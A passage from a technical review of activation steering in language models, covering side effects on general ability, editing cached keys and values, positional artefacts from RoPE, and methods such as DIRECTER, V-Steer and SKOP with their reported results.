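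Changing the language of the instructions did less harm to the intended effect. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built interventions for 500 concepts and tested them on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often still appeared in the languages other than English, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. The task stayed the same in these tests, whereas Hao and colleagues switched from choosing a letter to answering freely. A vector read at an answer letter may depend heavily on the multiple-choice format.

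Whether a vector works can depend more on the prompts it is applied to than on how similar they are to the prompts it was built from. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make models acknowledge cues in their written reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of science questions, where vectors from any of the datasets worked. A failure on new prompts may therefore mean that those prompts are hard to steer with any vector, which researchers can check by also testing a vector built from the new prompts.

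### Damage to other abilities

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering affects general ability by giving the 13-billion-parameter model 570 MMLU questions, reduced to two options each, and measuring the average probability of the correct answer. It was 0.63 without steering, between 0.59 and 0.65 at strength 1, and between 0.57 and 0.64 at strength −1. They concluded that steering barely affects general ability, but guessing would score 0.50, so the largest fall, from 0.63 to 0.57, removes almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

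Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B at strength 1 and found that perplexity rose on almost every topic. They measured it on the unsteered model's own answers. The unsteered model is likely to assign those answers a higher probability than the steered model does, so even a harmless change of style would raise perplexity somewhat. The result shows that steering affected topics it wasn't aimed at, but not that it made the answers on those topics worse.

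They also concluded that larger models withstand steering better, though their results only partly support this. As strength increased, the 70-billion-parameter model's answers lost coherence more slowly than the 8-billion-parameter model's, but the larger model did worse on MMLU under steering. It seems to keep writing fluently at strengths that already reduce its accuracy somewhat, so fluent output is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

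How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods. With one, the model stayed within about 3 MMLU points of its unsteered score at every strength tested. Another largely preserved ability when steering toward compassion but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 16 points when steering toward honesty. That method relies on a boundary between honest and dishonest states. Ordinary text fell on the dishonest side, so the method also steered tokens that needed no correction.

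Steering can change behaviours other than the target, as well as test scores. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open-weight models. The changes were widespread and often asymmetric. Steering toward one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakened the first. The changes were also regular enough for the researchers to predict before steering which behaviours would strengthen or weaken.

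Yang and colleagues compared the benefits and side effects of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two Gemma 2 models. They scored how clearly the answers expressed the target concept, along with fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. Stronger expression generally came with larger side effects. Activation steering sometimes expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model, but always with more damage overall. Methods that train the intervention tended to balance expression and side effects better than methods that compute it directly, such as the mean difference. Steering strength is adjustable, so the practical problem is to find a setting whose side effects are acceptable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) addresses this problem for contrastive activation addition by studying how to select and validate its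 operating range while keeping the method fixed.

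## Adding vectors to the cached keys and values

Most hidden-state methods add a vector at every new token, while cache steering changes the cache once, before the model starts generating text. Belitsky and colleagues see this as its main advantage because they expect its effect not to build up across layers and tokens, as the effect of repeated additions does. Whether they are right depends on how an edited cache entry affects later tokens.

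### The procedure

Researchers carry out the first step once for each behaviour. The other three run for every new prompt.

1. Build the key tensor $S^k_\ell$ and the value tensor $S^v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ from the last tokens of the matched prompts.
2. Run prefill on the new prompt.
3. At every layer, change the stored key $k_\ell$ and value $v_\ell$ of the prompt's last token:

$$k_\ell\leftarrow k_\ell+c^k S^k_\ell,\qquad v_\ell\leftarrow v_\ell+c^v S^v_\ell.$$

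4. Generate text from the edited cache in the normal way.

Keys and values have separate steering strengths, $c^k$ and $c^v$. Belitsky and colleagues chose a key strength of 0 and a value strength between 1 and 10 in nearly all of their main runs, so the edit usually changed only the values.

At a strength of 1, the edit adds the average difference to an entry. Later tokens then attend to an entry like the one that a prompt full of examples with worked reasoning would have produced, although the new prompt contains none.

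Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use the same operation to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a picture. A vision-language model converts the image into tokens and processes them along with the text. To get vectors for the image tokens, the researchers contrast pictures showing only the objects with pictures showing only the background. For the text, they contrast caption words that name objects with the remaining words. They add the resulting vectors once, after prefill, to the keys and values of all the image tokens and the last text token, then normalise the edited entries to keep generation stable. This changes hundreds of entries at each layer, whereas Belitsky's group changes one.

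### Why the prompt needs one more token

During prefill, the model fills the cache and also computes the probabilities for the first new token from the final state of the last prompt token. If the software edits that token's cache entry after prefill, the edit cannot affect those probabilities, so the first token of the reply is unsteered. This can matter a great deal, because a model that has already written "B" in answer to a multiple-choice question may be less likely to work through the options. Running the last prompt token again wouldn't help, because the model would compute a new, unedited key and value for it.

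Belitsky and colleagues append a neutral token, such as a newline or a space, to the prompt. The software fills the cache for the original prompt, edits the entry of its last token, and then runs the neutral token through the model. The neutral token attends to the edited entry at every layer, and its final state determines the first generated word. If the edited entry is earlier in the prompt, the prompt's own last token can attend to it, so no neutral token is needed.

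Processing the prompt in two parts doesn't change the result by itself. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that a model continuing from a stored cache produces the same text as one that processes everything from the start, apart from tiny rounding differences. But the neutral token changes the prompt slightly, so a fair unsteered comparison should include it too.

### Why the vector goes back to the same kind of token

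Belitsky and colleagues found that, for most datasets, cache steering worked best when they added the vectors to the same token they had taken them from. The token's position differs between texts, but they think the model uses it in each text to gather information about the prompt.

This has two plausible explanations. A difference vector records a change from the usual key and value of one kind of token, and the same change may mean something else when applied to a noun in the middle of a question. The heads that attend to the end of the prompt may also attend only weakly to that noun.

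The results from Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. Without steering, 47.4% of the image descriptions written by the model LLaVA-1.5 mentioned at least one object that wasn't there. The researchers measured the text vectors at the last text token. Adding them to that token alone lowered the figure to 40.8%, while adding them to every text token lowered it only to 45.2%. They averaged the image vectors over all the image tokens. Adding these to every image token lowered the figure to 16.8%, compared with 41.2% for a single token. The image result could be due to which tokens were edited or to how many. In the text comparison, though, fewer edits had the larger effect, so the number of edits can't be the whole explanation.

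### What an edited value does

Take one attention head, and let token $i$ be any token that the model processes after the edit. If the edit changes only the value of token $j$, the weights at that layer stay the same and the head's output for token $i$ becomes

$$\tilde o_i=o_i+a_{ij}\,c^v S^v,$$

where $S^v$ is now the part of the value tensor that belongs to this head. The output moves by the value shift times the attention weight. Suppose the edit raises one of the value's numbers by 0.6. A later token that gives the entry a weight of 0.2 sees the same number in its output rise by 0.12. If the weight is only 0.05, the rise is 0.03.

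The same edit therefore affects each head differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each stored value. If their weights on the edited entry are 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, their outputs move by 0.24, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.006. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a different part of its output matrix, so the four changes also enter the hidden state in different directions.

### What an edited key does

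Editing the key of token $j$ changes its attention score:

$$\tilde s_{ij}=s_{ij}+\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{q_i\cdot c^k S^k}{\sqrt d}.$$

In a head of 128 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is about 11.3, so the product of the query and the key shift has to be 11.3 to raise the score by 1. The softmax turns the new score into a new weight:

$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,e^{\delta}}{1-a_{ij}+a_{ij}\,e^{\delta}}.$$

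If a token has a weight of 0.2, raising its score by 1 increases the weight to 0.544 / (0.8 + 0.544), or about 0.40. The combined weight of the other tokens falls from 0.80 to about 0.60, and their relative proportions stay the same. Lowering the score by 1 would reduce the token's weight to about 0.08. If the token's weight is already 0.9, raising its score by 1 increases the weight only to about 0.96.

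Let $u$ be the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by the attention they receive. The key edit then changes the head's output by

$$\tilde o_i-o_i=(\tilde a_{ij}-a_{ij})(v_j-u).$$

A key edit can therefore only move the output towards or away from the value already stored in that entry, while a value edit can add something that no token in the prompt contained. If researchers edit both, the new attention weight multiplies the value shift. In the example, the rise of 0.6 would move the output by 0.24 instead of 0.12, in addition to the change from the key edit alone.

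The size and sign of $\delta$ depend on the query, which differs between heads and between later tokens, so a single key edit can raise attention to an entry in one head and lower it in another. RoPE also complicates key edits because it has already rotated the cached key. Pustovit abandoned key edits after they made the output incoherent.

### How much one entry can replace

Instructions in a prompt also act on later tokens through keys and values, so editing a cached entry can be compared with adding a token to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that adding the right vector to one token's hidden state can give an attention head exactly the output it would have had if the prompt were one token longer. The proof covers a single layer, holds everything else fixed, and requires a direction in the hidden state that changes the key without changing the value.

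Cache steering can easily meet that requirement because it sets the key and value separately. Suppose a later token's attention scores for the last prompt token and an added token would both be 1. A single cache entry can replace the two if its score is $\log(e^1+e^1)$, or about 1.69, and its value is the average of their values.

A second query might give the two tokens scores of 2 and 0. The replacement entry would then need a score of 2.13 and a value made up of 88% of the first token's and 12% of the second's, so a fixed value can't be right for both queries. Zhu and Zhu show that the match holds for a certain set of changes in the query, and that outside this set the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts generally shrink the set. An edited entry can therefore match an added token for some later tokens, but it is a poorer substitute for a long instruction.

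### What happens as the context grows

Every new token takes a share of each head's attention. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, each entry has a weight of 0.01 in a context of 100 tokens and 0.001 in a context of 1,000. A key edit that raises one entry's score by 1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7 in both cases. As the context grows, the edited entry's weight stays higher than the others but falls at almost the same rate.

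Trained models don't spread attention evenly, and some heads may keep attending to the end of the prompt throughout a reply. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. The prompts in each pair differed in one word, in phrasing, in language or entirely. The same human-written passage followed both, so any remaining difference in the hidden states came from the prompts. After $t$ tokens the difference was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. When the passage is 64 times as long, 5% to 10% of the difference remains, compared with less than 2% under perfectly even attention, where $\alpha$ is 1.

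An edited cache entry reaches later tokens by the same route as the rest of the prompt, so its effect on their hidden states should fade in a similar way. This is an inference, since Xiang did not edit any caches.

One remedy is to raise the prompt's attention scores as the text grows. Xiang tried a mild increase proportional to $\log t$. The models followed instructions better, but their perplexity rose slightly and they started to echo the instructions. In conversations with several turns, a constant increase with the same average worked equally well. A key edit gives roughly such a constant increase in heads where the queries stay similar, so it could also improve instruction following and cause the same echoing.

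Zhang and colleagues found that as LLaVA-1.5 wrote a longer description, image tokens received a smaller share of its attention. Editing the image tokens' keys slowed this decline, and the relative gain in their share grew as the description went on. The softmax would produce this growth even if the edit always raised the image tokens' attention scores by the same amount. For example, raising the scores by 1 multiplies a share of 0.5 by about 1.5 and a share of 0.05 by about 2.5.

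Some tokens receive too little attention for an edit to have much effect even at the start. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors to add to the hidden states of a few prompt tokens during prefill, and they attribute the effect mainly to the changes this makes in the cache. On a scale from 0 to 2, these were the best scores for how clearly the answers expressed the intended concept:

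| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four prompt tokens | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.24 |

Bao and colleagues explain the gap by the opening tokens, which contain only formatting and, apart from the very first, receive little attention.

They then compared vectors added to the first two and last two prompt tokens with vectors added to every token of the prompt and reply. The scores combined expression of the concept with relevance and fluency. On short instructions, the four-token vectors scored higher in all three models. On arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, they scored lower in the two Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66 and 0.49 against 0.64) but higher in the Qwen model (1.04 against 0.75). Dilution could explain the Gemma results, although the task changed as well as the prompt length.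 In the Qwen model, steering every token harmed the text so much that the four-token vectors scored higher despite their weaker effect over a long prompt.

### Whether a single edit compounds

Belitsky and colleagues argue that the effects of hidden-state steering compound from layer to layer and from token to token. Cached entries are fixed, so they think researchers can edit all the layers at once without risking this compounding.

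The argument is correct for the edited token. The model computes that token's hidden states during prefill and doesn't recompute them, so editing its key at layer 5 doesn't change its key at layer 6. After edits at all 32 layers, each stored vector has changed only by the shift added to it, whereas adding a vector to the hidden state at five layers leaves five copies of it in the states above. Later tokens can't change the cached entry either.

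Edits at many layers do accumulate in later tokens, though not in the edited one. The model computes each later token through all the layers, and the token attends to the edited entry at every layer. Suppose, for simplicity, that each layer adds a head's output to the hidden state unchanged, and that a later token gives the edited entry a weight of 0.2 at two successive layers, both with a value shift of 0.6. The first layer moves the token's hidden state by 0.12, and the second moves it by another 0.12. Further layers add more if their shifts point in a similar direction.

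The edit also affects later tokens indirectly. It slightly changes each later token's hidden state after the first layer, and the model computes the second layer's keys and values from that state. If those values shift by half as much as the hidden state, they shift by 0.06. A token that gives half its attention to such tokens receives another 0.03, which brings its total to 0.27. The model caches these altered keys and values, so the edit changes every later token's cache entries at every layer above the first.

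Hidden-state steering can add the full vector at every new token, so its effect can keep growing over a long reply. Cache steering avoids this source of growth because an edited cache entry affects new tokens only through attention, and the attention weight on that entry usually falls as the reply gets longer.

Xiang's work bears on whether the indirect contributions could outgrow this decline. The analysis separates direct attention to the prompt from relay, in which later tokens pass on what they have already received. For a transformer with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens, under mild conditions on the attention scores and hidden states, Xiang proves that the difference between two prompts eventually shrinks at least as fast as

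$$\frac{P(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

Relay can therefore slow the fading by logarithmic factors but can't prevent it. The bound is far too loose to be useful at realistic lengths, because with 32 layers and 1,000 tokens the logarithmic factor alone is about $10^{26}$. The measured decline is better evidence that a single edit fades when the text that follows is fixed. So is the finding that training suppressed relay in Pythia-160m, a small open model, within about a billion tokens.

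When a model writes freely, the edit also changes the text it produces, and that text can sustain a behaviour without further steering, as the sentences about weddings did. In experiments by Zhu and Zhu, briefly changing hidden states at the start of the reply still affected the format of the final answer after the model had reasoned. The effect could have persisted through the altered cache entries or through the words already written. Feeding the steered text to a model with an unedited cache would help to distinguish these explanations.

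Errors can compound in the same way. Zhang and colleagues argue that steering during decoding comes too late, after the model has formed a poor representation of the image, and that one invented object then leads to others. They found that one such method reduced hallucinations overall, but that a larger share of the remaining hallucinations belonged to a chain. An edit before the first word can prevent some initial mistakes, but once the model has written a mistake, later tokens attend to it with either method. Timing is also an incomplete explanation, because Zhang and colleagues describe the methods they criticise as changing the prompt's hidden states too.

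Belitsky and colleagues saw runaway output in one of their own experiments. They built a vector from answers formatted as "Strategy:" then "Solution:" and applied it to a model with 360 million parameters. Every reply began with "Strategy:", but about half then repeated the word in a loop. They suspect the steering was too strong, since they had not tuned it for each style. Very small models sometimes loop without steering, so the edit may not be the only cause. Still, the edited entry stays in the cache throughout, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

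## Why keys and values respond differently

Adding a difference vector to cached values usually works, but adding one to cached keys sometimes ruins the output. One possible reason is that RoPE has already rotated each cached key by an angle that depends on its token's position. Another is that keys affect the output only through the softmax, which can turn a moderate change in scores into a large change in attention weights.

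### How position gets into a key difference

The same token can have the same unrotated key at two positions, but RoPE rotates the key by a different amount at each. For example, RoPE might rotate one pair of numbers in the key a quarter turn further at the later position. If the cache holds (1, 0) for this pair at the earlier position, it then holds (0, 1) at the later one. Subtracting the later pair from the earlier one gives (1, −1). This difference comes entirely from position, and it is longer than either cached pair.

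The number pairs within a key rotate at different speeds, so a difference in prompt length affects some much more than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, making a prompt 500 tokens longer rotates 29 of the 64 pairs in the last token's key by at least another quarter turn.

The prompts that Belitsky and colleagues use to induce reasoning are prone to this error because the positive prompts are always longer than the negative ones. Averaging over many prompts removes part of the error. Because prompt lengths vary, the fastest-rotating parts of the keys point in all directions and largely cancel, which also removes most of any real difference between the positive and negative keys in those parts. The slower-rotating parts are consistently rotated further in the positive keys, and that difference remains in the average.

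Subtracting before rotation avoids the problem. Let $\bar k$ be a key before RoPE and $R_j$ the rotation at position $j$, so that the cache holds $R_j\bar k$. The difference vector and the edit to the key at position $j$ are then

$$S^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\bar k(p_n^+)-\bar k(p_n^-)\right],\qquad k_j\leftarrow k_j+c^k R_j S^k.$$

In the example, both unrotated keys are (1, 0), so their difference is correctly zero. The edit also has to rotate the difference vector before adding it. If the difference is (1, 0) before rotation and the edited token's key has made a quarter turn, the correct addition is (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) would have the same effect as adding (0, −1) before rotation. Software can read keys before the model rotates them, or use each token's position to rotate cached keys back.

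Belitsky and colleagues do not specify which keys they subtract. They used Hugging Face's transformers library, which rotates Llama keys before caching them, so vectors taken straight from its cache would contain the artefact. Their main results hardly depend on this, because they set the key strength to zero in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset they list.

Value differences avoid the artefact because RoPE doesn't rotate values. Prompt length can still affect them in other ways, since the model computes values from hidden states that may depend on prompt length.

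Pustovit tested joining caches that held the facts for 200 questions, each of which required combining information from two passages. Qwen3-8B answered 84.0% correctly from a single cache. Accuracy fell to 78.0% when Pustovit joined two caches computed separately, probably because both started at position 0. Computing the second cache as a continuation of the first raised accuracy to 84.5%, but it also let the second text attend to the first, so position may not account for the whole loss.

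### Storing new keys without rotation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, leave the prompt's keys alone and add new entries to the cache. They run a reminder, such as a description of a personality trait, through the model and store the keys and values of its descriptive words. Selected heads can then attend to these entries as well as to the conversation. The keys are unrotated, and the method also removes the rotation from the query when it computes their scores:

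$$s=\frac{\bar q\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt d}.$$

Unlike an ordinary key's score, the reminder's score does not depend on distance from the query. The same unrotated query therefore gives the reminder the same score at the start of a conversation and after thousands of tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on personality questionnaires. Their score was how far the target trait moved minus the average movement in the other traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the added entries scored 0.775, compared with 0.645 for a written prompt and 0.185 for contrastive activation addition. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the prompt scored highest at 0.355, compared with 0.270 for the added entries and 0.115 for contrastive activation addition.

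They also changed the requested style partway through a conversation. Qwen3 followed the new style more closely with the added entries than with either alternative, but a judge model rated its replies lower than those with a prompt (7.75 against 8.54).

Keys can therefore help steer a model when the method handles position separately. These results don't show how much leaving out the rotation contributed, because the method also adds new entries instead of changing existing ones and exposes the new entries only to heads whose queries match the reminder.

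### Pustovit's test of value steering

Pustovit compared the two kinds of edit more directly by building caches from the code examples with and without error checks, then adding the difference to the whole cached prefix of a new coding prompt. Only 27% of outputs were syntactically valid code when both keys and values were edited at strength 1, compared with 100% when only the values were edited.

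Pustovit attributes the incoherent output to the rotation, which is plausible because code with extra checks tends to be longer, so matching lines can be at different positions in the two caches. But the softmax's sensitivity to many changed scores at once could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. If the experiment were repeated with keys subtracted before rotation and the output stayed coherent, that would show the rotation was the cause.

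The value-only edits then went through a range of strengths. The score counts how many of nine defensive patterns, such as error handling and type checks, appear in the code, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Strength | Score, Qwen3-8B | Score, Llama-3.1-8B | Valid code, Qwen3-8B | Valid code, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
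| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 27% |

Qwen's best steering strength is close to the point where its output collapses. At strength 2 every output was valid, but at strength 3 only a fifth were. Llama's score peaked at strength 1.5 and then declined gradually, and its code was still valid at strength 3.

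Text in the prompt worked better than either, scoring 3.67 in Qwen and 3.80 in Llama. Pustovit compares the raw scores and describes value steering as about half as strong as the prompt. Measured from the unsteered score, the best value edit achieved 43% of the prompt's improvement in each model.

Editing only the middle third of the layers gave Qwen the same score as editing all of them, 1.93. In Llama it gave 2.27, or 80% of the full improvement. Editing the last third left Llama at its unsteered score and raised Qwen's only from 0.60 to 0.67. This resembles the pattern for hidden states, where vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers. Editing the early layers raised Qwen's score to 1.20 but lowered Llama's slightly, to 1.33.

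The test has only 15 tasks, and Qwen's improvement from 0.60 to 1.93 amounts to 20 more patterns out of a possible 135. Pustovit also chose the best strength on the same tasks used to report the result, which tends to overstate it. In another experiment at the same strengths, the defensive vector scored only 1.27 in Qwen and 1.87 in Llama. The scoring matches patterns in the text of the code, so an error handler that does nothing useful can still raise the score, and valid syntax doesn't mean the program works.

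That other experiment also combined the defensive vector with one for well-documented code. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.0003 in Qwen and 0.040 in Llama, and adding both preserved most or all of each one's effect. But the vectors weren't specific to their intended traits. In Llama, the documentation vector raised the defensive score slightly more than the defensive vector did, to 1.93 against 1.87, and the defensive vector produced more documentation than the documentation vector did, 3.80 against 3.53. Both vectors may mainly make the code longer or more thorough.

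### Style against facts

Value steering can also interfere with information already in the cache. Pustovit loaded Qwen's cache with the passages needed to answer 200 questions, then added a vector for a formal, detailed style to the values in the middle layers. Up to strength 0.7, accuracy stayed between 72% and 73%, while a formality score rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Accuracy then fell to 67% at strength 1, 55% at 1.5 and 40.5% at 2.

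Without the passages, the model answered 20.5% correctly. Steering at strength 2, which worked best for Qwen's code, therefore removed more than half of the benefit of having the passages. The test counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected string, and steering lengthened the answers from 35 words to 55. Longer answers are more likely to contain the string by chance, so the measured drop may understate the real loss of accuracy.

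Asking for the style in the prompt avoided this trade-off. With both the facts and the request in the prompt, accuracy was 77.5% and formality was 0.26. Value steering reached similar formality only at a strength of about 1, where accuracy was about ten points lower.

### One key or a whole prefix

Belitsky and colleagues report no collapse from key edits. They varied the key strength from 0 to 0.4 in Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, and accuracy changed only slightly. It peaked at 56.4% at a strength of 0.3, compared with 53.7% for the unsteered model in their main experiment. They used lower strengths than Pustovit and edited one token, whereas Pustovit edited a whole prefix.

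The number of edited keys matters because attention weights depend on differences between scores. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising only the last token's score by 1 changes the weights to 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. The first token still gets twice the weight of the second.

If a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a key edit that changes their scores by −1, 0 and 1 changes the weights to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The token that had the largest weight now has the smallest. Doubling the strength of the edit makes the weights 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. A value edit is more predictable in the same layer, because doubling its strength doubles the change in the head's output.

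Editing the keys of the whole prefix can reorder attention in every head and layer, whereas editing one token's key can only raise or lower that token's share of attention. If its score rises far enough, that token can still take most of a head's attention, so editing a single key is safer only at moderate strength.

The accuracy test might also miss mild damage. When a model gives no recognisable answer, Belitsky and colleagues make it choose one of the available labels, so an occasional garbled reply can still count as correct. A collapse like the one Pustovit saw, however, would have pushed accuracy towards chance level.

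Editing many keys doesn't always cause a collapse. Zhang and colleagues changed the keys of every image token in LLaVA-1.5 and reduced hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5 converts every picture into the same number of tokens, so if the text before the picture also matched, the keys they compared would have had the same rotations. They also normalised the edited entries. Matching rotations and normalisation would both protect against the problems Pustovit encountered.

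### Multiplying keys

Some methods multiply cached vectors instead of adding to them. This changes how strongly the model responds to text already in the prompt, without requiring a difference vector or introducing a new direction.

Multiplying a key by a constant also avoids the positional artefact, because scaling a key after RoPE has rotated it gives the same result as scaling it before. The key's attention scores scale by the same factor, so a factor of 100 turns a score of 0.5 into 50 and a score of −0.5 into −50. A head whose query matches the key then gives it almost all its attention, and a head whose query points away from the key gives it almost none.

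*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) multiplies the keys of the instruction in a prompt by 100. Its method, DIRECTER, prevents this from overwhelming the output by comparing steered and unsteered predictions at every step. It accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers, keeping those with the most influence, and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

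For example, if the unsteered model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, steering can make the model choose the second token but not the third. If the second token had a probability below 0.20, DIRECTER would skip the steered computation. DIRECTER can therefore change the text only where the unsteered model does not strongly favor one token.

The safeguard was essential. When Kang and Kim steered a fixed number of layers at every step without it, steering one or two layers helped slightly, but steering more than two reduced accuracy sharply. With the safeguard, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 77.5% to 81.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy stayed stable for factors from 10 to 100,000, probably because the softmax weights were already close to 0 or 1.

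Multiplying the keys of random prompt tokens gave 79.2%, so about 40% of the improvement did not depend on choosing the instruction's tokens. Some of the benefit may come from repeatedly making small changes to uncertain tokens, regardless of which tokens the model attends to.

Kang and Kim found that multiplying keys worked better than multiplying values. They note that the softmax keeps the attention weights summing to one after a key edit, while a value edit needs a separate correction. Without one, multiplying a value by 100 makes its contribution to the head's output 100 times as large, which could easily outweigh the rest of the hidden state. This is a reason to avoid large factors, but small ones may still work.

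### Multiplying values

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had good results with smaller factors in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. Their method, V-Steer, is for prompts in which the user's message contradicts the system message, which should take priority. It multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user instruction by 0.25.

V-Steer does this only in selected heads. After prefill, it calculates how much each instruction contributes through each head to the score of the model's most likely first token. It then edits the heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's.

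Suppose an attention head gives the system instruction a weight of 0.2, the user's instruction 0.3 and the rest of the prompt 0.5. Multiplying the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user instruction's values by 0.25 has the same effect on the output as changing the weights to 0.7, 0.075 and 0.5. These weights no longer add up to one, but the rest of the prompt contributes as much as before. Multiplying the attention weights by the same factors would require rescaling them to 0.55, 0.06 and 0.39 so that they add up to one, which reduces the weight on text that has nothing to do with the conflict between the two instructions.

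Three models from the Llama and Qwen families followed the system instruction in 4% to 18% of conflicts without steering and in 70% to 92% with V-Steer. Multiplying attention weights, with the same amount of tuning, achieved 58% to 79% and was worse in every setting. It also slowed generation by a factor of 2.4 because it prevents the software from using its fastest attention routines. V-Steer, which edits the cache once, had almost no effect on speed.

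Selecting which heads to edit affected stability more than accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues edited every head instead of a selected subset, accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of replies stuck in repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%.

V-Steer can also suppress text the model needs. One version treats the entire user message as lower-priority text. On MMLU, where that message contains the question, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.1% to 57.6%. With gentler suppression, which multiplied the user message's value vectors by 0.75, the score was 64.2%. At that setting, the model followed the system instruction in 60.6% of conflicts, compared with 6.8% without steering.

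Kang and Kim favour keys and Zeng and colleagues favour values, but they tested different ways of changing attention, on different tasks. Multiplying a key by 100 can raise or lower attention to it, depending on the query, whereas the attention method that V-Steer outperformed always raises attention to the system instruction and lowers attention to the user's. DIRECTER strengthens one instruction, while V-Steer has to strengthen one and weaken another. Reducing an instruction's values weakens it without redistributing attention to other tokens.

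### When attention leaves the tokens a task needs

Changing attention can make a model better at following an instruction but worse at the task. PASTA, an earlier method, reduces attention to everything outside the instruction. Kang and Kim tested it on maths problems with a required answer format. With PASTA at its standard setting, Llama-3.1-8B followed the format 99.2% of the time, up from 79.2%, but its maths accuracy fell from 82.7% to 48.1%.

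Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this problem by adding difference vectors to queries. If the vector is $r$ and the steering strength is $c$, the score of token $j$ changes by $c\,r\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect on the softmax, so only the difference between the changes for two tokens $j$ and $m$ matters:

$$\delta_j-\delta_m=\frac{c\,r\cdot(k_j-k_m)}{\sqrt d}.$$

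For a key edit, the query and the added vector swap roles. If the edit adds $cS_j$ and $cS_m$ to the cached keys of tokens $j$ and $m$, where $S_j$ and $S_m$ include any rotation, the changes in the two tokens' scores differ by $c\,q\cdot(S_j-S_m)/\sqrt d$. In both cases, attention moves towards the token whose score rises more, even if the task depends on the other token.

Luo and colleagues measured this movement by finding the smallest set of tokens that received 80% of a head's attention without steering. In contexts of about 250 tokens, this set had fewer than 30. Query steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest of the context, and did so more as its strength increased. In one maths problem, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt.

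When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the query steering vector that lay along the main directions in which keys vary, the model recovered its performance on ordinary tasks. But removing directions that covered only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect. Query steering works by moving attention, so a useful correction has to prevent the harmful movements without preventing the others.

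Their method, SKOP, compares the keys of focus tokens with those of other tokens on a set of ordinary tasks. It finds the few directions that account for at least 90% of the differences and removes them from the steering vector. It does this only in the 20% of heads where the vector most disturbs attention to focus tokens. Attention can still move from one focus token to another. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

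| Test | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Accepting correction, rated 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage. Ordinary query steering caused such large losses partly because Luo and colleagues chose the strengths that steered most effectively, without considering the model's other abilities. Still, SKOP's advantage supports their explanation. When they tested the two parts of the steering vector separately in the high-risk heads, the part SKOP keeps produced most of the steering effect, and the part it removes caused most of the damage.

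The difference was clearer in longer contexts. The researchers steered the model to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched for a fact hidden in a text. At 1,000 tokens, the model found the fact more than 99% of the time with either method. At 16,000 tokens, it found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering, and 88.2% with SKOP. It used quotation marks in 36.4% of replies with query steering and 71.6% with SKOP.

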